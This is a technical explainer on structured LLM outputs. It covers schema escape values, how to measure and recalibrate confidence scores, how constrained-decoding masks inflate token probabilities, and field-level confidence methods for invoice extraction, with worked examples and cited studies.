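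Most relevant to schema design is a small comparison on 115 meeting transcripts. In the main test the models only saw the schema in the prompt. For three models, Singh and colleagues also had the provider enforce it:

| Model | Valid outputs, prompt only | Valid outputs, enforced | Correct values, prompt only | Correct values, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 95.6% | 23.7% | 27.0% |
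| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3% | 86.9% | 19.0% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% | 80.8% | 18.0% | 17.3% |

An invalid output scores zero for all its values, so part of the change in accuracy comes from a change in how many outputs are valid. Dividing correct values by valid outputs roughly removes that effect. Accuracy within valid outputs rose from 27.6% to 28.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and changed by less than a percentage point for the other two models. Enforcing the schema therefore seems to have had almost no effect on the values, much as Nguyen and colleagues found for mathematics problems.

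It is odd that enforcement left up to a fifth of outputs invalid, and that GPT-5.4 did worse with it than without it. Singh and colleagues don't explain this, but one possible cause is that outputs were cut off at the test's limit of 2,048 tokens. The comparison also doesn't test whether models invent values for missing information, because the questions had answers.

### Choosing a schema

The best-supported choice is to add an escape value to every field that a document might leave unanswered, starting with fields that have a fixed list of values. Adding one cut GPT-5.5's rate of invented values from 100% to zero, and "N/A" entries substantially reduced padding in open-weight models. Escape values did little for most of the small models in PhantomFill, so a company that uses a small model should measure how often it selects the escape value.

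OpenAI's service requires every field to be present, so an escape value is also the only way to make a field optional there. Developers can miss this rule. In the forum thread *API rejects valid JSON schema*, a developer complained that the service had rejected a schema with a field not marked as required.

Text fields need an escape value too, even though a model can write a disclaimer in them. A program that receives "no quote available" will probably store it as a quote, and an invoice system could record "not stated" as a supplier's name.

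dottxt, the software vendor that also writes its name as .txt, recommends dividing fields into a required core that the application can't work without and optional fields for everything else. It gives no measurements. The advice is sensible for the optional fields, but a value can be essential to the application and still be missing from the page. The accounting software needs a total, and a coffee stain may have covered it. One solution is to let the model return a different object for the whole invoice, with a status and a reason, as Opus did without being asked. Usman proposes training models to do this, but did not test it as an option in the schema.

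Lists should have no minimum length unless every document is certain to meet it. If the application can't handle an empty list, the developer can check for one afterwards and send the document to a person. A minimum also doesn't ensure that a list is complete. In one of Chavan's tasks, a model had to call one function to search the web and another to send an email, but the schema's minimum was one call. Qwen3-0.6B made only the search call, and constrained decoding accepted it. Llama-3.2-1B made both calls in one set-up, but the text of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

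OpenAI's developer guide recommends running evaluations to find out which structure works best. For the payment terms, the company could test this version:

```
"payment_terms": {"type": ["string", "null"],
                  "enum": ["14 days", "30 days", "60 days", "other", null]}
```

The value "other" is for invoices that state terms the developer did not list, such as 45 days. Without it, the model would have to choose between a wrong number of days and a `null` that wrongly reports the terms as missing. The control invoices should include a few with unlisted terms, because a test that only deletes information would not reveal this problem.

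## Measuring whether confidence scores are calibrated

A model that is allowed to return `null` can still return a wrong answer. A confidence score helps customers find such answers only if the score is reliable, which depends partly on how the system produces it.

### Where the scores come from

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model to state one along with its answer. This works with any model, but the scores tend to bunch near the top of the scale. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from three small open-weight models, ten for each mathematics question. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers usually had high scores too.

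A second source is the probability the model gave to each token as it wrote. For an answer of T tokens, the usual score is the geometric mean:

```
score = (p1 × p2 × ... × pT)^(1/T)
```

One confidence score is calculated by multiplying the probabilities of an answer's n tokens and taking the nth root. Without the root, a long answer would get a low score simply for being long. The score requires no extra model calls, but some vendors don't disclose the token probabilities it needs.

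A third source of confidence scores is agreement among repeated replies. The evaluator asks the same question many times and uses the share of replies that match the answer being scored. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, so this method would have correctly given those answers a low score. But a model that repeats the same misconception every time gets a high score.

The fourth is a second query, often called P(True). It shows the model the question and the answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and takes the probability of the token "true" as the score. The score depends on who appears to have given the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) presented identical answers to six open-weight models, either as the model's own or as the user's. Confidence in answers presented as the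 model's own was higher by an average of 16 percentage points with P(True) and 18 with stated percentages. Presenting the answer as the user's is therefore an easy way to reduce overconfidence. Because this change in wording alters the scores, a calibration result applies only to the prompt that produced them.

### A worked example

Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and gives each answer one of two scores:

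| Score | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 540 | 90% |
| 0.70 | 400 | 240 | 60% |

A reliability diagram plots the share of correct answers against the confidence score. For a calibrated system, the points lie on the diagonal, where share and score are equal. Here both points, (0.95, 0.90) and (0.70, 0.60), lie below the diagonal, so the system is overconfident.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers at each point. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each score and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better for both.

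```
ECE   = 0.6 × |0.90 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.70| = 0.07
Brier = (540 × 0.05² + 60 × 0.95² + 240 × 0.30² + 160 × 0.70²) / 1,000 = 0.156
```

AUROC measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. In this example it is 0.71.

The measures can disagree, as two other ways of scoring the same answers show:

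| Scores | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.70, as above | 0.07 | 0.156 | 0.71 |
| 0.78 for every answer | 0 | 0.172 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 and 0.60 in place of 0.95 and 0.70 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.71 |

Because 78% of all the answers are right, a constant score of 0.78 is perfectly calibrated. It is also useless for finding errors, since every answer has the same score. The Brier score exposes this because it combines calibration with discrimination:

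```
Brier = 0.172 (constant score) − 0.022 (separation) + 0.006 (miscalibration) = 0.156
```

The separation term grows with the difference in accuracy between the high-scoring and low-scoring groups. The last term is the average squared distance from the diagonal. Unlike ECE, AUROC measures separation but not calibration. It depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it at 0.71.

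Near-constant scores also occur in practice. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training models to state their confidence. After training with one of these methods, a 30-billion-parameter model had an excellent ECE of 0.023 on mathematics but an AUROC of 0.508, barely better than chance.

### How bins and sample size affect ECE

Real scores take many values, so evaluators group them into bins, often ten of equal width, and compare the average score in each bin with the share of correct answers. A wide bin can hide errors because overconfidence at some scores offsets underconfidence at others. Suppose the answers scored 0.70 had been right 80% of the time instead of 60%. With separate bins, the ECE would still be 0.07, but a single bin holding all 1,000 answers would have an average score of 0.85 and an accuracy of 86%, for an ECE of 0.01.

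Narrow bins have the opposite problem of inflating ECE. Each bin holds few answers, so its share of right answers varies by chance. ECE ignores the direction of each gap between confidence and accuracy, so chance gaps add up instead of cancelling out. A perfectly calibrated system would have an average ECE of about 0.07 with 200 answers spread evenly over ten bins, and about 0.007 with 20,000 answers.

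An evaluator can find the chance level by simulation. A program randomly marks each answer right or wrong, using the answer's confidence score as the probability that it is right, and then recalculates ECE. It repeats this many times. For the 1,000 answers in the worked example, the chance level is about 0.01, so the measured ECE of 0.07 indicates real miscalibration.

### How the sources compare

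Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, compared three of the sources on mathematics and factual questions, using nine open-weight reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters:

| Source | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
| Token probabilities | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
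| Agreement with 100 other samples | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |

Agreement is clearly best, but it takes about a hundred times as much computation per answer. Zollo and colleagues did not test a second query, but Guo, Gu and colleagues did in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026). It reduced the share of wrong answers that had a confidence above 0.5 from 88.5% to 39.7%. ECE barely changed, falling from 0.357 to 0.340, so the second query mostly moved the miscalibration elsewhere.

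The later stages of training tend to make token probabilities less reliable. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to compare base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which are trained to follow requests. Llama 3.1 8B's ECE was 0.066 as a base model and 0.167 after tuning, in the usual chat format. Gemma 3 4B's rose from 0.062 to 0.421. Customers nearly always use tuned models, so evidence about base models doesn't carry over to them.

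### ConfidenceBench

The models in those comparisons are small. ConfidenceBench (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tests the stated confidence of 15 commercial models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The questions are split equally among spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, recall of particular words from well-known texts, and facts that nobody could know without direct access. One question in the last category asks for the colour of a kiosk on a certain Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026.

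Each model answered every question three times, giving a letter and a probability. A system that guesses among the four options and always reports 25% has an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that.

This baseline is a little misleading, because it belongs to a system that is right a quarter of the time. A fairer one is the Brier score a model would have had by stating its own overall accuracy for every question. The last column gives that figure, calculated from the published accuracies:

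| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | Brier with a constant score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

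Opus 4.1 is one of the five models that do worse than calibrated guessing, but its scores contain useful information. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have done just as well by reporting 69% every time. Flash-Lite would have done far better by reporting a constant score, because nearly all its scores were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and they bore little relation to whether the answer was right.

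The paper's main finding is that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is not the best calibrated. The Brier scores it cites are weak evidence for this. The top two scores are equal to three decimal places, and Opus 4.6 comes first only on the unrounded figures, while Gemini's score had a standard deviation of 0.012 between runs. The Brier score also depends on accuracy and discrimination, so it can't show which model is better calibrated.

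Opus has a lower ECE than Gemini, but that gap is also within the variation between runs, and with 200 questions, chance probably accounts for some of each figure. The best evidence is a smoothed ECE that avoids bin edges, which is 0.059 for Opus and 0.115 for Gemini. The claim is probably right about these two models. However, GPT-5 Standard's ECE is slightly lower than Opus's, so Opus is not clearly the best calibrated of the 15 models.

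The benchmark treats each refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence, which is calibrated by construction. GPT-5 Nano failed to give a usable answer 18.7% of the time, so its calibration may look better than it is. Most refusals were on the word-recall questions, and most of those concerned copyright.

### Other questions and newer models

The same two leaders are much less well calibrated on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions. Scale AI, which publishes the leaderboard, calculates calibration error from each model's stated confidence. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives Scale AI's February 2026 figures as 46% for Opus 4.6 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are root-mean-square errors, which give more weight to large gaps than ECE does, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of this size. Opus 4.6 got only 34% of the questions right and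 Gemini 3.1 Pro only 46%, and their stated confidence was evidently not low enough to match.

Part of the calibration error may come from mistakes in the answer key. An outside investigation suggested that about 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers could be wrong. When the key is wrong, a model that gives the correct answer with high confidence is marked wrong and looks overconfident.

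Evidence on newer models is less complete. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that when recent proprietary models judge whether a text is faithful to its source, their verdicts are more consistent with their stated confidence than those of earlier generations. A judge can be consistent in this sense and still be wrong. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked the developers' own reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They describe this as an illustration rather than a full survey, but a customer still can't count on the developer to supply calibration results.

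### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers can train for calibration with a reward based on the Brier score. If c is the confidence the model states, one common version, known as RLCR, is:

```
reward = 1 − (1 − c)²    if the answer is right
reward = −c²             if the answer is wrong
```

A model that states confidence c and has probability p of being right has an expected score of p(2c − c²) − (1 − p)c², which simplifies to 2pc − c². This is largest when c = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. A right answer never scores lower than a wrong one, which discourages deliberately bad answers given with low confidence.

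Guo and colleagues used the same reward, written differently, on factual questions. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. Such gains may come partly from information the model already has. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) found a signal in the internal activity of three small models that tracked their accuracy well but was almost unrelated to their stated confidence.

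Training on one subject also helps on others, though less. All the models below trained only on mathematics:

| Method and model | ECE on mathematics, before and after | ECE on other questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CALIBER, 7B | 0.208 → 0.028 | 0.472 → 0.157 |
| CALIBER, 30B | 0.137 → 0.022 | 0.478 → 0.178 |
| CoCA, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.54 → 0.09 | 0.66 → 0.14 |
| RLCR, Qwen3-8B | 0.344 → 0.145 | 0.469 → 0.312 |
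| CalibSFT, then RLCR, Qwen3-8B | 0.344 → 0.086 | 0.469 → 0.182 |

CALIBER has the model state its confidence before reasoning and again after answering. The first score should match the share of the model's attempts at the question that succeed, and the second should predict whether this particular answer is right. CoCA, which Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Confidence Before Answering*, asks only for the first score, so a system can decide what to do with a question before the model answers it.

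Wang and colleagues designed CalibSFT to fix a weakness in the reward method. A model learns only from the scores it outputs, so if it nearly always outputs 0.95, it rarely learns that 0.4 would have received a higher reward. CalibSFT trains the model on examples whose scores cover the whole range before the reward training begins.

Every method in the table improved calibration on unfamiliar questions, but the remaining error there was 1.6 to 8 times as large as on mathematics. Better calibration also didn't always make the scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, CALIBER lowered the 7B model's scores to about the right average level and cut its ECE from 0.419 to 0.093, but AUROC barely changed, from 0.584 to 0.585.

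The result for CoCA is also uncertain. Li and colleagues' ECE of 0.14 is an average over two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA. When Finlay and colleagues trained a 7B model with a simplified version of CoCA, the model's ECE was 0.130 on TriviaQA but 0.661 on SimpleQA. Their version left out CoCA's separate rewards for the score and the answer, and the method may depend on that separation.

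### When the questions change

Calibration depends on both the system and the population of questions. For example, the 30B model with near-constant scores got 83% of the mathematics questions right, and its scores matched that accuracy. On SimpleQA it got 5% right and its ECE was 0.756, so its scores must still have averaged about 0.8.

Less extreme models have the same problem. Wang and colleagues found that, after reward training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics questions than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

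A change in the mix of questions can also break calibration. Suppose a company's assistant gives a score of 0.95 to many answers about staff policies. Of these answers, 98% are right when the question concerns a current policy and 83% when it concerns an older one. If 80% of the questions concern current policies, then 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 83% = 95% of the answers are right, and the score is perfectly calibrated overall. If the share of questions about current policies later falls to 40%, only 89% of answers with that score are right. Even before the change, the score was too high for answers about older policies, but this wasn't visible in the overall figure.

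A calibration test therefore needs the customer's own questions, with a separate check for each main kind.

### What recalibration can repair

If the scores are wrong in a consistent way, the company can correct them without changing the model. In the worked example, it would replace 0.95 with 0.90 and 0.70 with 0.60. When scores take many values, isotonic regression can correct them by fitting a step function that never decreases. Temperature scaling divides all the model's raw token scores by one number before converting them to probabilities, so it requires access to those raw scores. A number above 1 makes the model less confident.

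These corrections work well on the kind of data used to fit them but can make calibration worse on other data. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied temperature scaling to a version of Llama 3.1 that had an ECE of 0.178 on multiple-choice questions. A temperature fitted on similar questions lowered the ECE to 0.022, but one fitted on general instructions raised it to 0.251. Fitting on general instructions also raised the ECE of one of the three other models, by a smaller amount.

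Recalibration also can't improve the ranking of the answers, because it moves every answer with the same score together. The 60 wrong answers that scored 0.95 would still be among the highest-scoring after the correction. To distinguish them from the correct answers with the same score, the company needs new information, such as the kind of question. In the policy example, a separate correction for each kind would replace 0.95 with 0.98 for current policies and 0.83 for older ones, which would improve both calibration and discrimination.

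Fitting a correction normally requires graded answers, but Zollo and colleagues fitted one without them. They generated two answers to each question, recorded whether they agreed, and fitted a step function that predicts agreement from the first answer's token probability. This cut ECE from 0.197 to 0.069 on average but did not improve AUROC. The method assumes that agreement is a good guide to correctness, so it can't detect mistakes the model makes consistently. When they fitted the correction on one set of mathematics questions and tested it on another, ECE was 0.140, worse than the 0.101 for the uncorrected scores.

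Some graded local answers are therefore still needed, if only to check the result, and they should not be the ones used to fit the correction. If 600 graded answers share one confidence score and 90% of them are right, the accuracy at that score is known to within about 2.4 percentage points. With 100 answers, the margin is about six points, which is larger than the five-point correction from 0.95 to 0.90.

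## Confidence scores for schema-constrained outputs

Constrained decoding masks the tokens that a schema disallows and rescales the probabilities of the rest. A system that takes its confidence scores from the rescaled probabilities can report high confidence in a value that the model gave very little probability before masking.

### How masking inflates a score

Suppose a schema asks how people reacted to a post and permits only "mixed", "positive" and "negative". The post has no replies, and the model gives most of its probability to saying so:

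| Value | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 0.90 | 0 |
| "mixed" | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| "positive" | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| "negative" | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The three permitted values have a total probability of 0.10, so rescaling multiplies each by ten. The system returns "mixed" with a score of 0.60, although the model gave it 0.06. The 0.60 is the probability of "mixed" if one of the three values must be chosen. A customer who reads it as the chance that the reaction was mixed will be misled.

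Some evaluators instead use entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible tokens. *When Model Editing Meets Service Evolution* (2026), a study of recommending online services, found that constrained decoding consistently lowered entropy, which makes outputs look more certain. Masking can also raise entropy. In the example above, it rises from 0.41 to 0.90 (using natural logarithms) because the mask removes the dominant answer.

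### Recovering the unmasked probabilities

A company that runs its own model can save each token's probability before applying the mask. It can also recompute the probabilities afterwards by passing the prompt and the finished output through the model without the mask. This pass is quick because it generates no new text.

Dmitriev and Liba (2026), of the sports video company WSC Sports, used a second pass of this kind in *Native Association*. Their small model, constrained by a strict grammar, lists the athletes in a broadcast image with their teams and shirt numbers. The extra pass takes about 150 milliseconds, a tenth of the generation time. The scores usually ranked correct shirt numbers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.879. Of the numbers the model read, 71% were correct overall, and 96% were correct in the higher-scoring half. The scores were still too high on average, with an ECE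 of 0.12 to 0.15.

These results show that unmasked scores can be useful, but they don't show how much removing the mask helped. One of the paper's other scores used rescaled probabilities and was nearly useless for predicting errors, but so was the score for an athlete's position in the image, which used unmasked probabilities. To isolate the effect of the mask, an evaluator would have to calculate the score from both kinds of probabilities for the same field.

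It isn't always obvious whether a system's reported probabilities include the grammar mask. Documentation from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says that vLLM, a popular program for running language models, normally applies the mask before its sampler runs. A reply in the vLLM forum thread *How to get probs directly* says that the sampler calculates the reported probabilities. If both are right, those probabilities may already include the mask, even if they are labeled raw.

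A simple test can show whether a particular set-up reports probabilities from before or after masking. The evaluator asks what colour grass is, using a schema that permits only "purple" and "orange" and a prompt that mentions neither. If the reported probabilities of the two colours add up to about 1, they were calculated after masking. Before masking, both should be close to zero.

### How much probability the mask removed

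*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "feasible mass" for the total probability the model gives to the permitted tokens. In the example of the post without replies, it is 0.10. A low feasible mass at the start of a value is itself a warning, because it means the model would probably have written something the schema doesn't allow without the constraint.

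Feasible mass is much less informative at the start of the output. In one of Reddy and colleagues' examples, a model has to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and return the answer as JSON. The feasible mass is near zero for the first few tokens, but only because the model would have begun with a word such as "Ok" if it were not constrained. An evaluator who averaged the feasible mass over the whole output would mostly be measuring the model's tendency to answer in prose.

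In an example from Reddy and colleagues, a model constrained to produce JSON answered 27 with a probability of 0.46, when the correct answer was 14. When the model wrote a free draft before the JSON, it answered 14 with a probability close to 1. Across six models and four sets of reasoning problems, drafting raised average accuracy from 32.9% to 43.5%. Drafting also makes the token probabilities easier to interpret, because the schema mask then removes less probability.

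Low feasible mass can also be a false alarm. If the model had given its 0.90 to "Mixed" with a capital M, the mask would have removed that too, and "mixed" would have been the right answer despite its unmasked score of 0.06. An evaluator can tell the two cases apart by checking the most probable blocked tokens. Adding an escape value such as "insufficient_evidence" to the schema is usually simpler, because the model can then return that value and the score applies to it.

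### When an API hides the numbers

Many customers can't see token probabilities. Goh and Mueller (2026) note in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* that Anthropic's models and some reasoning models from OpenAI and Google don't provide them.

An evaluator can still estimate how much probability a mask removes by adding an escape value and running the same input repeatedly. If the model returns "insufficient_evidence" in 18 of 20 runs, the "mixed" it returned under the original schema deserves little trust. The estimate is rough, since 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true share from 68% to 99%. The method also fails with models that ignore escape values, as most small models in PhantomFill did.

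A second option is to ask a model whether the source supports the returned value. A third is to run the output through an open-weight model and read its token probabilities, but these describe the open-weight model's uncertainty, which may differ from that of the model that wrote the answer.

### Scoring a field of several tokens

Most values take several tokens, so the evaluator has to decide which tokens to count and how to combine them. Forced punctuation and field names are the same whether the value is right or wrong, so they are not evidence that it is right. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), four-fifths of the generated tokens belonged to the JSON syntax or to a longer explanation. The paper's main token score therefore uses only the answer's tokens, with probabilities recomputed without the mask that enforces the schema.

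A confidence score computed over the whole output can hide a doubtful value. Suppose an output has 20 tokens, of which two form the value and have a probability of 0.5 each, while the rest have probabilities close to 1. The geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.93 over the whole output and 0.50 over the value.

There are three common ways to combine the tokens of a value:

```
sum           = log p1 + log p2 + ... + log pn
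length mean   = sum / n
decision-only = log p added up only where the permitted values diverge
```

The sum of the token log-probabilities is the logarithm of the product of the token probabilities, and the length mean is the logarithm of their geometric mean. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) proposes a score for values from a fixed list that counts only the tokens that distinguish one permitted value from another. If a schema permits "very positive" and "very negative", the score counts the word "positive" or "negative". It counts "very" only if the list also contains values that begin differently.

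The choice can change which value scores highest. Suppose a support ticket can be labelled "billing", which is one token, or "card payment not recognised", which is four. The model gives "billing" a probability of 0.60 and "card" 0.40. After "card", the schema forces the other three words, and each has an unmasked probability of 0.95.

| Score, converted back from logarithms | "billing" | "card payment not recognised" |
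|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Length mean | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Decision-only | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The length mean favours the longer label because its three easily predicted words raise the average. The sum slightly favours the shorter label here. The decision-only score depends only on the choice between "billing" and "card".

Cook and Song found that when models returned labels in JSON, picking the label with the highest length mean gave an average accuracy of 68.1%, compared with 71.5% when the mean covered only the decision tokens. For Gemma 4 E4B, using only the decision tokens raised accuracy from 50.8% to 71.3%. Skipping the forced tokens also cut decoding steps by 88% to 96% on the three largest label sets.

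Numbers and reference codes are different because earlier digits rarely determine the next one. If a ten-digit invoice number has one digit per token and each token has a probability of 0.98, the geometric mean is 0.98 but the product is 0.82. The product better indicates whether the whole number is right, since one wrong digit makes it useless. For very short values, the method hardly matters. Dmitriev and Liba tried the geometric mean, the ordinary mean and the lowest token probability on shirt numbers, and the choice made no real difference.

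### Token scores and stated confidence compared

Cook and Song compared these scores with other sources of confidence, using 11 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models sorted texts from five datasets, including bank customers' questions, newsgroup posts and claims to fact-check. The number of possible labels ranged from 3 to 151, depending on the dataset. The averages below leave out the two Llama models, which were much less accurate than the rest.

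| Source of confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among 10 samples | 72.4% | 0.569 | 0.254 | 0.255 |
| Stated percentage, after the label | 72.2% | 0.658 | 0.212 | 0.231 |
| Stated in words, after the label | 72.3% | 0.636 | 0.150 | 0.202 |
| Second query, P(True) | 72.4% | 0.741 | 0.227 | 0.235 |
| Token score, sum | 72.3% | 0.764 | 0.223 | 0.232 |
| Token score, length mean of decision tokens | 72.3% | 0.754 | 0.185 | 0.211 |

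Across all versions, scores based on token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.77, compared with 0.57 to 0.66 for stated or sampled confidence. The word scale had five levels, from "Not at all confident" to "Completely confident", which Cook and Song converted to 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. The word scale was the best calibrated on average, but it ranked answers less well than the same models' percentages, probably because five levels leave many answers tied.

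None of the averages in the table is good enough to use without correction. Giving each output a constant score equal to the model's accuracy on that dataset would have produced an average Brier score of 0.20 or lower, which is better than every row in the table. The token scores contain more information than a constant, but they are so overconfident that their Brier scores are worse. Cook and Song suggest temperature scaling on a small labelled set, but they didn't test it. Some models did well without it. Qwen 3.5 9B, for example, had an ECE of 0.053 and an AUROC of 0.793 with the score in the last row.

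Agreement among samples did worst here, but it was clearly the best source in Zollo and colleagues' tests on mathematics and factual questions. The difference is probably because Cook and Song's models gave a short label without reasoning first, and seem to have repeated the same label nearly every time. The resulting ECE of 0.254 is close to the 0.276 that a constant confidence of 100% would have produced.

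### Confidence as a JSON field

Many developers add a confidence field to the schema. Cook and Song tested placing this field before and after the label, without constrained decoding. Placing it after the label raised average AUROC from 0.618 to 0.658 for percentages and from 0.606 to 0.636 for the word scale. For percentages, AUROC rose for all 11 models, by amounts ranging from 0.004 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.136 for Qwen2.5 7B. ECE barely changed for percentages, and accuracy was about the same with either placement.

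A model writes from left to right, so its confidence score can reflect the answer it chose only if the score comes after the answer. A score that comes first can reflect only how hard the input looks. The developer should therefore put the confidence field last and check that the returned JSON keeps that order.

Even when the confidence field comes after the answer, it may hardly vary. *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Huawei researchers, asked Qwen3-4B to solve mathematics problems and then fill in a field called "is_confident" with yes or no. The model answered yes 97.5% of the time. The probability of "yes" in that field was more informative than the word, but it had an AUROC of only 0.665 and an ECE of 0.219.

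The model's internal activity contained much better information. Li and colleagues trained a detector to recognize answers that were wrong but confident, and used it to adjust the model's calculations just before it filled in the field. AUROC rose to 0.903, and 82.2% of the wrong "yes" responses became "no", as did 10.8% of the correct "yes" responses. The method needs access to the model's internals, so customers using a commercial API can't apply it.

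Adding a confidence field also changes the output format, which may change the answers, so the evaluator should grade the scores against the answers produced with them. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* reports that answers were 80% accurate with the field and 81% accurate without it. That difference is small, but it might be larger in another system.

### From classification to facts and documents

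Cook and Song's results may not carry over to factual recall. In their tasks, the text contains all the information needed for the answer, and the uncertainty comes mainly from ambiguity. A review that praises the food and complains about the service could reasonably be "mixed" or "negative", and the token probabilities can reflect that. When someone asks a model for a person's birthday, the uncertainty is about whether the model learned the date, and it may give a high probability to a wrong date.

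A fixed list of labels also makes rescaling less harmful. Cook and Song's scores are all relative to the permitted labels, but they still rank answers well because nearly every text has a correct label on the list. Two of the datasets include a label for texts that fit nowhere else or lack enough information, which was missing in the example of the post without replies.

Reading an invoice falls between the two. The answer is usually on the page, but the model may misread it, and its token probabilities may be high even when it does. Suppose a smudged scan turns Northgate's total of 560 into 580 before the text reaches the language model. The model receives "Total due 580" and returns 580 with a probability of 0.99. That score is reasonable for the text it received. But if one scan in ten has such an error, only about 89% of the totals with that score will be right.

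Asking the model again doesn't help, because each attempt starts from the same faulty text. A model can also misinterpret a legible page in the same way every time. In an example from *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model returned the time a document was printed as its date of issue, with a stated confidence of 94%.

### Field-level methods for extraction

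Several teams have therefore added evidence from outside the model. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) describes ExtractConf, a system from the software company Perfios. It has GPT-4o read each invoice twice, once looking for particular fields and once listing whatever it finds. A separate classifier then combines 40 signals, including whether the two readings agree, how sharp the image is and how confident the text-recognition software was.

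Jin and colleagues work for OCBC, a Singaporean bank that would use such a system rather than sell it. Their classifier checks whether a value is legible, whether it appears where similar documents put that field, and whether it passes rules such as net plus tax equals gross. It also checks whether a second model returns the same value. These are the AUROC figures for both systems:

| Study and documents | Best simple score | Combined score |
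|---|---|---|
| Kumar, real invoices | 0.744 | 0.928 |
| Jin and colleagues, real invoices | 0.736 | 0.915 |
| Jin and colleagues, advertising order forms | 0.629 | 0.928 |
| Jin and colleagues, synthetic invoices | 0.614 | 0.997 |

The simple scores are stated confidence and agreement among five samples. Kumar's study also includes average token probability. The last row is probably the least relevant to a real company, because synthetic invoices follow clean templates. Jin and colleagues' combined score for the misdated document was only 8%.

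The gains look larger than they are because both classifiers were trained on graded examples, unlike the simple scores. When Kumar trained a classifier on little more than token probabilities and entropy, its AUROC was 0.880, up from 0.705 for the plain average. Most of the improvement came before the system used any information about the document's legibility. Jin and colleagues didn't include a token-probability baseline, so we can't tell from their study how well a similar classifier would have done.

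Kumar argues that document quality matters more than the model's own uncertainty, partly because a classifier using only text-recognition signals reached 0.896. This is plausible for bad scans, but the test had only 267 fields, so a difference of 0.016 could easily be due to chance.

Kumar reports a headline accuracy of 99.1% after sending the least certain 20% of fields to a person. This can't be right for the remaining 80%, because only 73.3% of all the fields were correct, so even a perfect confidence ranking could give at most 73.3 / 80 = 91.6% accuracy. The 99.1% may be true for a smaller group of fields.

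Both classifiers need graded documents, which a new customer may not have. Goh and Mueller's method, CONSTRUCT, needs neither training examples nor token probabilities. It calls a language model five times, with different instructions to score the whole output, score each field, or list suspicious fields. It then averages the results.

In the CONSTRUCT paper's example, an invoice dated 12 February 2024 has a total of $1,530.00, but the output gives the date as 2024-02-31 and the total as 1530.50. CONSTRUCT scores those two fields 0.03 and 0.16, and the correct supplier and currency 0.99 and 0.98, so a reviewer would know to check the date and total.

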